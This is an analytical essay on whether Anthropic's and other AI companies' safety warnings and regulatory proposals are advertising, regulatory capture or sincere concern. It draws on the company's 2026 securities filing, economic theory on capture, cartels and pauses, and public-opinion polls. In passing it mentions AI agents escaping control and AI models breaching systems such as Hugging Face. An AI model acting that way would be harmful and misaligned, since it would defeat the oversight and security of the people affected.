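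The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic lost unusually little by talking about existential risk, which set its products apart from competitors', and that this would not be true of a signed securities filing. This is partly right, because investors can sue over false statements and important omissions in a prospectus. But investors who lose money usually complain that a company hid a danger, seldom that it described too many. A sincere company and a strategic one therefore have the same legal reason to mention extinction. The threat of a lawsuit adds more credibility to a filing's reassurances than to its warnings.

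The length of the warnings isn't much of a guide either. Mills reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe its risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, so current legal habits may explain much of the length of Anthropic's warnings.

The tone of the filing is more useful evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and also downplaying its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic had believed that danger attracts investors, it would have had good reason to emphasise danger here. Its restraint suggests that the company or its lawyers expected the opposite, which counts against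 step 3 of the advertising argument.

That doesn't make Anthropic look especially candid. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had published an essay about AI agents taking over the internet. A company that sounds more frightened in its essays than in its prospectus may be tailoring its message to the audience, although lawyers would probably have toned down any company's prospectus.

### Why the share price can't settle the question

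Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale. Sources had predicted this two days after Amodei's September essay, in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026).

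Investors would pay a great deal for Anthropic's growth even if the company had never mentioned danger, so we can't conclude that the warnings produced the valuation. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Some investors may even have paid less because of its commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

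Anthropic's share price is an especially poor guide to what investors think about extinction. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Anthropic's shares would then be worthless, but so would a supermarket's, so that risk gives the investor no reason to prefer the supermarket. The risk of a smaller disaster could, because Anthropic might have to pay for the damage.

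Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering, and by 4 December they stood about 45% above that price, according to *Fortune*. The rise overlapped with the alarm over encryption, which could be taken as evidence that warnings of danger attract investors. It can't have been a response to the joint statement, which came out on a Saturday, after the market had closed for the week. Investors may have guessed earlier that Anthropic was involved, but they would have learned about a remarkable ability and a danger together, and the share price can't show which one they were paying for.

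Economists use event studies to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share. They first estimate how the share usually responds to the market, then calculate its abnormal return on the day of the announcement:

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

Here R is the share's return that day, R_m is the market's return, α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If α = 0 and β = 1.5, and the market rises 2%, the share should rise 3%. If the share rises 5% instead, its abnormal return is 2%.

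A single result like this means little when a share is volatile. If abnormal returns typically vary by 4 percentage points from day to day, 2% is well within the normal range. An average of 2% over 16 separate warnings would be fairly persuasive, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, in this case to 4/√16 = 1 point. By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days, too few even to estimate β well. Most of its best-known warnings also came before it had a public share price.

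To solve the problem of mixed news, researchers would need to compare warnings with announcements of similar abilities that came without a warning, rather than just collect more data. The September fall in chip shares doesn't provide this comparison, because traders were mostly reacting to the prospect of lower spending on chips.

### What a warning can cost

Warnings can drive customers away. A business may hesitate to give an AI agent access to its records after the developer explains how such agents escape control. Customers can also object to the precautions. OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, Axios reported, which left other customers without them.

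Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how expensive a safety position can become, although the dispute didn't begin with a warning. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

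If a model causes a disaster, victims who sue can quote the company's own published warnings to show that it knew what might happen. But staying silent could be worse, because courts often treat a company's failure to disclose a known danger as a fault in itself. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a company a reason to warn about dangers it knows of, whether or not it cares about them, but no reason to invent others.

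Regulators may respond by restricting the company that warned them. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). After several breaches by AI models, including OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is hard to tell how much of that pressure came from the companies' warnings, because the breaches would have alarmed people anyway.

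These costs make warnings less attractive as pure advertising, but they don't show that warnings lose money overall. A company lists possible harms in a filing without saying how likely they are, and it has no duty to list the customers its warnings attracted. A better test would be a warning that clearly threatened a company's income when it needed the money. Sharma (2026) urges investors in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* to find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

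Outside shareholders would struggle to overrule that authority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the directors. If Anthropic misses a target and releases a model its staff wanted to hold back, it will be hard to blame the stock market.

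## Safety proposals read as a bid for regulatory capture

A company that uses warnings as advertising has to impress customers or investors, but one that wants to profit from regulation has to persuade only lawmakers. Since 2025, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of trying to profit from regulation, and he repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the alleged scheme, in which Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them, and start-ups and open-source models disappear.

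Other critics worry that the rules will be too lenient. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is sincere but that he wants the industry to police itself. Both complaints are about regulatory capture, since a rule can serve existing firms by keeping competitors out or by requiring little of the firms it regulates. A rule that required expensive paperwork without making anyone safer would do both.

### How an industry acquires regulation

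The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate him with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

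Stigler asked why American oil refiners wanted limits on imported oil instead of cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new companies. The US aviation regulator, for instance, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

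Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted trucking restricted. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where long railway journeys meant that trucks competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The role of road quality suggests that lawmakers also cared about damage to the roads, so even Stigler's example shows private and public interests shaping the same rule.

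An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler "overclaims" by writing "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of Stigler's claim, which the economist Sam Peltzman defended. Regulation can make people safer and still favour large firms. The trials that American regulators require are far easier for big drug companies to afford than for small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

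Stigler found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the limits on oil imports, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. His theory therefore predicts that lawmakers will often regulate small AI developers lightly whatever the large ones want, so an exemption for small firms is weaker evidence of a large company's good intentions.

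### When a costly rule pays

Companies can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm facing many small competitors. The small firms don't have to go out of business for the dominant firm to gain. It only needs their higher costs to push up the market price by more than its own average cost, which happens when

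ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms describe responses to a price rise: ε measures how readily customers buy less, and ε_s measures how readily the small firms produce more.

If σ = 0.6, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' costs raises the price by 9 / 2.25 = $4. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, so that ε = 4, the price rises by only $1.50.

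Many costs of complying with a safety rule are the same for a company of any size. A developer needs lawyers, security staff and outside testers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. In a hypothetical case, these cost $20 million a year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
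| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 50% |
| Profit or loss after the rule | $980 million profit | $15 million loss |

The large developer can easily afford to comply with the rule, which would ruin the small one, but the large developer doesn't necessarily gain. If the small developer closes and its customers bring the large one $12 million in extra profit, the large developer is still $8 million worse off than before the rule. It profits from the rule only if at least two such competitors close.

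Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that a company can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs, even when its own rise by as much as its rivals' or more, because fewer companies remain to share the market and they compete less fiercely. So a developer can't refute the charge of seeking regulatory capture just by pointing out that it would also have to obey the rules it proposes.

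If companies with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt, the small developer would keep its $5 million profit, while the large one would pay $20 million and gain nothing at the small one's expense. A company just below the limit might still hesitate to grow, because at a 30% profit margin it would need about $67 million in extra revenue to cover the cost of compliance. Stigler expected regulation to slow the growth of new firms in this way, though the cost would hardly deter a developer that hoped to earn billions.

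### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, was surprised that companies sometimes worried he might get rid of expensive rules. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they can sell illegal alcohol while legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason for the law, and regulators are content because it is easy to administer.

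In AI, scientists with no stake in any company could be the Baptists, and a developer that expects to gain from mandatory testing could be the bootlegger. The comparison isn't exact, because bootleggers ignore the law they support and Anthropic would have to follow it. One person can also be motivated by both principle and gain.

Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. Investors in AI start-ups save money if there are no rules, and people who fear concentrated power supply a moral argument against them. Sacks, a venture capitalist, makes the moral argument himself. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Worrying about centralization is reasonable whether or not his investments benefit.

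Knowing that bootleggers support a Sunday closing law doesn't tell anyone whether it reduces drunkenness.

### Testing and security standards

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI much as the US regulates aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would need independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

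According to Kahn, Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The computing threshold fits this claim, since a start-up that trains small models would pay nothing to comply. A start-up that wanted to reach the frontier would already need an enormous amount of money. If its training run cost $1 billion, spending $20 million on compliance would add only 2%.

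Delay might be a bigger burden than fees. Sacks predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval at a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. But a queue for frontier models would delay Anthropic's own best products, while less capable models could go straight to market. It would be odd for a company seeking capture to ask for that, unless it expected to get through the queue faster than its rivals.

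Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the same testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If compliance costs $20 million, and Anthropic already spends $18 million while a rival spends $5 million, the rule would cost Anthropic another $2 million and the rival another $15 million. The $13 million difference is a real advantage, but it matters little between companies with billions in revenue. Anthropic might also want competitors to follow its practices because they are good practices.

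Kahn accepts that large companies find it easier to comply with rules, but points out that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison shows that safety rules needn't destroy competition, but not how many AI companies would survive at the frontier, because competing there can take a billion dollars of computing and opening a restaurant takes far less money.

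### Licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new government agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw a licence. He also said that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. OpenAI was then the leading company in the field, so critics suspected that he wanted licensing to keep competitors out.

Licensing is the proposal closest to what Stigler described, because nobody can enter a licensed market without an official's permission. American trucking companies needed federal licences to carry freight between states. Stigler found that the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though more than 5,000 applications arrived each year.

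OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit a plan to create a licensing system. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot, so licensing could have protected it.

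He may have changed his mind because his competitors had grown too big to keep out, or because a new administration disliked regulation. His record is also consistent with a company that welcomes regulation in general but resists the specific rules that would bind it, which fits Karpf's complaint better than Sacks's.

### Limits on open models

Stigler pointed out that industries try to suppress substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine. Open-weight models are such a substitute in the AI industry. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) notes that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind the leaders and give away the kind of model that Anthropic and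 OpenAI sell.

In Salop and Scheffman's terms, free models make it easy for customers to leave, so the leading companies can't raise prices much. Restricting those models would probably be worth more to Anthropic and OpenAI than any testing rule. But there is also a strong safety argument for restricting the most dangerous ones, because a developer can't take back published weights and users can remove the safeguards.

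Amodei said in August that he wanted "rules of the road" that would leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. His June proposal doesn't make clear how. It would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, which a company that publishes its weights can't meaningfully do. He also wanted officials to be able to reverse a release. Without an exception for open models, these two requirements could effectively ban them at the frontier. The proposal may have been incomplete, since Amodei presented it as a first step. A bill that spelled out the exception would be better evidence of his intentions than another assurance.

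### A pause and the cartel comparison

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that a call for a pause doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture. In most of Stigler's examples, established firms keep growing while regulation shuts other firms out. But a pause would stop the leading AI companies from building the products they most want to sell.

However, companies can also profit by agreeing to restrain themselves, as members of a cartel do when they produce less so that they can charge more. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking whether the competitors had a good reason. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. A court might treat AI differently because of the scale of the danger,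 but a company could spend years in litigation before finding out.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

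| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The same numbers could describe two companies deciding whether to keep to a price-fixing agreement. Whether the public benefits depends on why slowing down together is worth 3 to each lab. It may prevent a disaster, which helps everyone else too, or it may let the labs charge customers more for older products.

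Even if the labs did want a cartel, a pause would raise their profits only if it also covered the rivals that could catch up with them. For example, a leading lab that earned $10 billion a year from its current models and spent $6 billion developing new ones would make a profit of $4 billion. If every developer in the world paused for a year, the lab could save the $6 billion and keep its customers, so its profit would rise to $10 billion. If only the leading labs paused, open-model and Chinese developers might catch up after three months. If the lab then lost 90% of its revenue, it would earn $3.25 billion over the year and end it without a lead.

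Tabarrok is right about a pause that binds only the leaders, but a pause that binds everyone could be very profitable for the leaders. Someone who feared a catastrophe would also want a worldwide pause, so the proposal's scope doesn't show the motive behind it. A limit on spending or prices during the pause would help, because it would remove the profit and keep the safety benefit.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the labs organise a pause. If each lab decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal agreement is the riskiest, and the features that would make it effective, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove it existed. The labs could reduce the risk by each hiring the same auditor, who would tell them when to pause.

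If Congress required the pause, most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The suspicion of capture might grow, though, because the government would then be enforcing the cartel. Stigler noted that companies often want officials to police their agreements. A law would at least let outsiders argue over the terms in public. The consumers suing the AI companies over the September slowdown also treat a law differently from a private agreement. Huamani reports that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

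The exemption has little political support. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question counts against Sacks's theory, since a company wouldn't benefit from a rule that kept out competitors but also bankrupted it, though Trump and Sacks may have had different rules in mind.

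### Who would check the evaluators

Karpf's main practical objection is to the outside evaluators whom Amodei promised to let into Anthropic. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them, Karpf writes, but Anthropic would be inviting its own. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

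He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and only authority that Anthropic could take away. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has also questioned whether such evaluators are independent.

These are good objections to the voluntary version. They apply less to Amodei's June proposal, which would assign the testing to either a government agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government. In September he also asked governments to require embedded evaluators. But an evaluator that depends on a company for its income still has a reason to be lenient. A public body could solve much of this problem by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the evaluators itself.

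Karpf also mentions an alternative from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. This would give the companies much less influence over the rules, but the commission would often act only after someone had been hurt.

### What the Associated Press's analysts suspected

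In late September the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain from warning about AI's dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the industry was more comfortable talking about unproven future threats than about present problems such as surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and AI in warfare. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes her saying that militaries already use AI systems "to kill people".

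A company can influence regulation by changing what lawmakers pay attention to, without changing the text of a bill. But Shoker's criticism only partly fits Amodei. Amodei's June essay discussed mass surveillance, called for rules on autonomous weapons and said AI companies should cover the increases in electricity prices that data centres cause. The Associated Press also listed hacking by AI agents among the neglected problems, but it was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

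Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to please investors before selling shares. He said they could present themselves as the safest choice to attract money and computing power that might otherwise go to smaller rivals. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). The companies could build this moat from their reputations, without any new regulation. His explanation is therefore closer to the advertising theory than to regulatory capture, and exempting small firms from regulation wouldn't prevent such a moat.

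An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to its recent training pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's answer suggests that it didn't invent its position for the share sale, though it could still have expected to benefit all along.

### What the companies supported and fought

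A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would support laws that heavily burden small developers and oppose exemptions for them. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would praise it in speeches but oppose actual bills. The record since 2024 gives some evidence about both motives.

California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, some of which weakened the bill by limiting when the state could sue a developer before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

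In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements instead. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

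OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that strict safety rules benefit large AI companies. Anthropic might have expected the bill to hurt it less than its rivals, but that would be a much smaller advantage than a market without competitors.

The exemptions are weaker evidence against self-interest than Amodei suggests. They count against Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but Anthropic's main competitors are all too large to benefit from them. Anthropic's support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China looks more self-interested, since those restrictions come close to a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. Amodei may still be right that the restrictions make the world safer.

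The companies and people connected with them have also spent money on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the first funders of Leading the Future, a group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed the politician who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted than the company's own letters.

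Observers sometimes confuse the views of a company's employees with those of the company. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) said that Anthropic had signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, though it also described the signatories as employees of AI companies. An employee may sign a statement because the employer isn't doing what the signatories are asking for.

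### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls were aimed at foreign access, but Anthropic suspended the models entirely to comply. The government allowed them back on 1 July but, according to SmarterX, kept the power to pull them again.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had abilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's. That month's executive order had described the government's access to new models as voluntary and said it did not create a licensing system. In October, an analysis in *Lawfare* concluded that the US had one in practice.

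Regulators took Anthropic's best products off the market for almost three weeks, which they would hardly have done if the company had captured them. The company also seemed unable to predict what they would do. On the seventh day of the shutdown, Mowshowitz put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly under 50% in *AI #173*. He argued that no filter could separate offensive from defensive hacking as precisely as the situation seemed to require without removing much of Fable's ability to write code.

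The withdrawal shows that the executive branch could control the release of models without any of the laws Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic may still have had influence, since companies can shape some rules and lose badly on others. Stigler observed that regulation always brings powerful outsiders into an industry's decisions. A company that asks for government control can't be sure who will exercise it.

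The order also suggests another self-interested reason to want a testing law. In his June essay, published within days of the withdrawal, Amodei said that the government's power to block models should cover only the four named dangers and come with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would make it harder for officials to stop a model for other reasons. Anthropic already had cause to want that after its dispute with the defence department, and other companies might want it too. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Tech Brief* quotes Paul Lekas of a software trade group, who complained that there was no established process for assessing models before release and described "a fair amount of discontent with the uncertainty".

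Clear limits on what officials can do would protect Anthropic's revenue, but they would also protect its customers, its competitors and anyone who worries about a government choosing which AI companies succeed.

### Sincere, beneficial and self-serving at once

Three questions about a company's proposal are separate: whether the company believes in it, whether it would help the public and whether the company would profit from it. A testing rule might prevent $500 million of harm a year, raise customers' bills by $150 million and earn the company that proposed it an extra $10 million. The public would be $350 million better off, and the company's chief executive might have supported the rule even without the extra profit.

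If the same rule prevented only $120 million of harm, the public would lose $30 million. The company would still make its $10 million, and the chief executive could be just as sincere, so lawmakers can't judge the rule by the company's profit or the executive's motive. They need to know how much harm the rule would prevent, and the company may know more about that than anyone else.

Motives matter more when lawmakers are writing the details. A company that believes in testing may also prefer a test that suits its own models, and may honestly think that test is the best one. Lawmakers could offer smaller developers free testing by a public laboratory, which would remove much of the company's advantage without making the test easier. A company that opposed this change would need to explain why. One that supported it might be sincere or might expect it to fail, but lawmakers could make the change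 without knowing which.

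## Whether the public believes safety claims, and when it believes too much

Lawmakers can judge a testing rule without deciding what a company's motives are. But voters influence which rules lawmakers take up, and most voters know AI companies only from the news and from using their products. After the warnings of September 2026, several polls seemed to show that Americans believed what AI leaders were telling them. Believing them could mean believing that AI is dangerous, that the people warning about it are sincere, or that their companies' safeguards work. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone and that Dario Amodei honestly agrees, but that Anthropic's safeguards are useless.

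### What the polls asked

Politico's poll began on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. It is the only one of that autumn's main polls known to have asked about motive, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared opinion in 2023 and 2026.

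| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result | Belief measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Danger |
| Politico, same poll | As above | Do AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it, or is it marketing? | About half said they believe it, 26% said marketing | Sincerity |
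| CBS News | Published 18 September | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will | Danger |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Danger, indirectly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Danger |
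| Quinnipiac, same poll | As above | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all | General trust |
| YouGov | 2026 | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Danger |

The questions are paraphrased except where quoted below.

Americans were about twice as likely to think AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings as to think the warnings were marketing. But the question set real belief against marketing, so respondents who thought the leaders were both frightened and selling something had no obvious answer. About a quarter chose neither. The reported options also left out regulatory capture and holding back rivals, so the 26% who chose marketing may not include everyone who suspected an ulterior motive. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026)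 concluded that the public was by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll supports that conclusion about the leaders' sincerity, but it doesn't show that people got their fear of AI from them.

Much of the worry predated Amodei's essay. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Had they picked a side, Pew's figure could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%, so the comparison gives no sign that concern rose. Quinnipiac also found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

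The rise in concern about AI ending humanity since 2023 was mostly among liberals. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned. By 2026 the share had risen 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Liberals may have grown more worried because a president they distrust was dismissing the danger, but the figures alone can't show that.

Answers about extinction also depend heavily on the wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which is a lower bar than "likely". "Concerned" is also a lower bar, since a person who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably be very concerned.

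Only 6% of the voters in Jain's sample named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. They may not have thought much about their answer, or they may have doubted that politicians could do anything. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him, said he could do nothing to control AI.

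### Believing the warning and distrusting the messenger

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These two groups must overlap by at least 73 + 74 − 100 = 47%, so nearly half of American adults, at a minimum, share the fear and distrust the executives who voice it.

Many people also seem to think AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. About half of Politico's respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, but only 24% of Quinnipiac's had some or a lot of trust in them. Even if everyone who trusted the leaders also thought them sincere, about a quarter of Americans would still think them sincere without trusting them. This estimate is rough because the polls had different samples and took place about two weeks apart.

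People can believe a company's warnings about AI and trust the company less because it keeps building the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the obvious response to a company that says its technology will become vastly more powerful: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Some people conclude that the company is lying about the danger, while others believe the warning and conclude that the company is behaving recklessly.

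A general question about trust can't show whether people believe AI companies' safety warnings. In November YouGov asked Americans, ["How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?"] A respondent could give a low rating because of job losses, electricity bills or an executive's politics, and have no view on warnings of extinction.

 That question, from YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), measures reputation more than belief in any particular claim.

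Surveys can ask narrower questions and still lose the distinction by averaging the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and separately whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. A company could do either without the other. But the paper averaged both answers with a rating of trust in AI companies, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Someone who rates the companies 4, answers "yes" on safety and answers "no" on control averages (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4, the same score as someone who is unsure about all three.

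None of the poll results above measures whether people think the safeguards work. The closest is Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People can want independent standards without thinking the safeguards are failing, but they evidently don't want the companies to be the only judges. *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports a survey for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth among the bodies that adults thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind government regulators and two kinds of scientific organisation.

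### Whether the source matters

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans to test how much the messenger matters. Some participants read that AI saves energy, others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, so the researchers could compare responses to the same message from different sources.

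Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. Good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

The content therefore mattered far more than the source, but neither source was selling AI, and the journalist was passing on scientists' findings. An AI executive has a stake in what people conclude. The experiment doesn't test signalling theory's prediction that people should discount an executive who says AI saves energy and pay more attention to one who admits it wastes energy.

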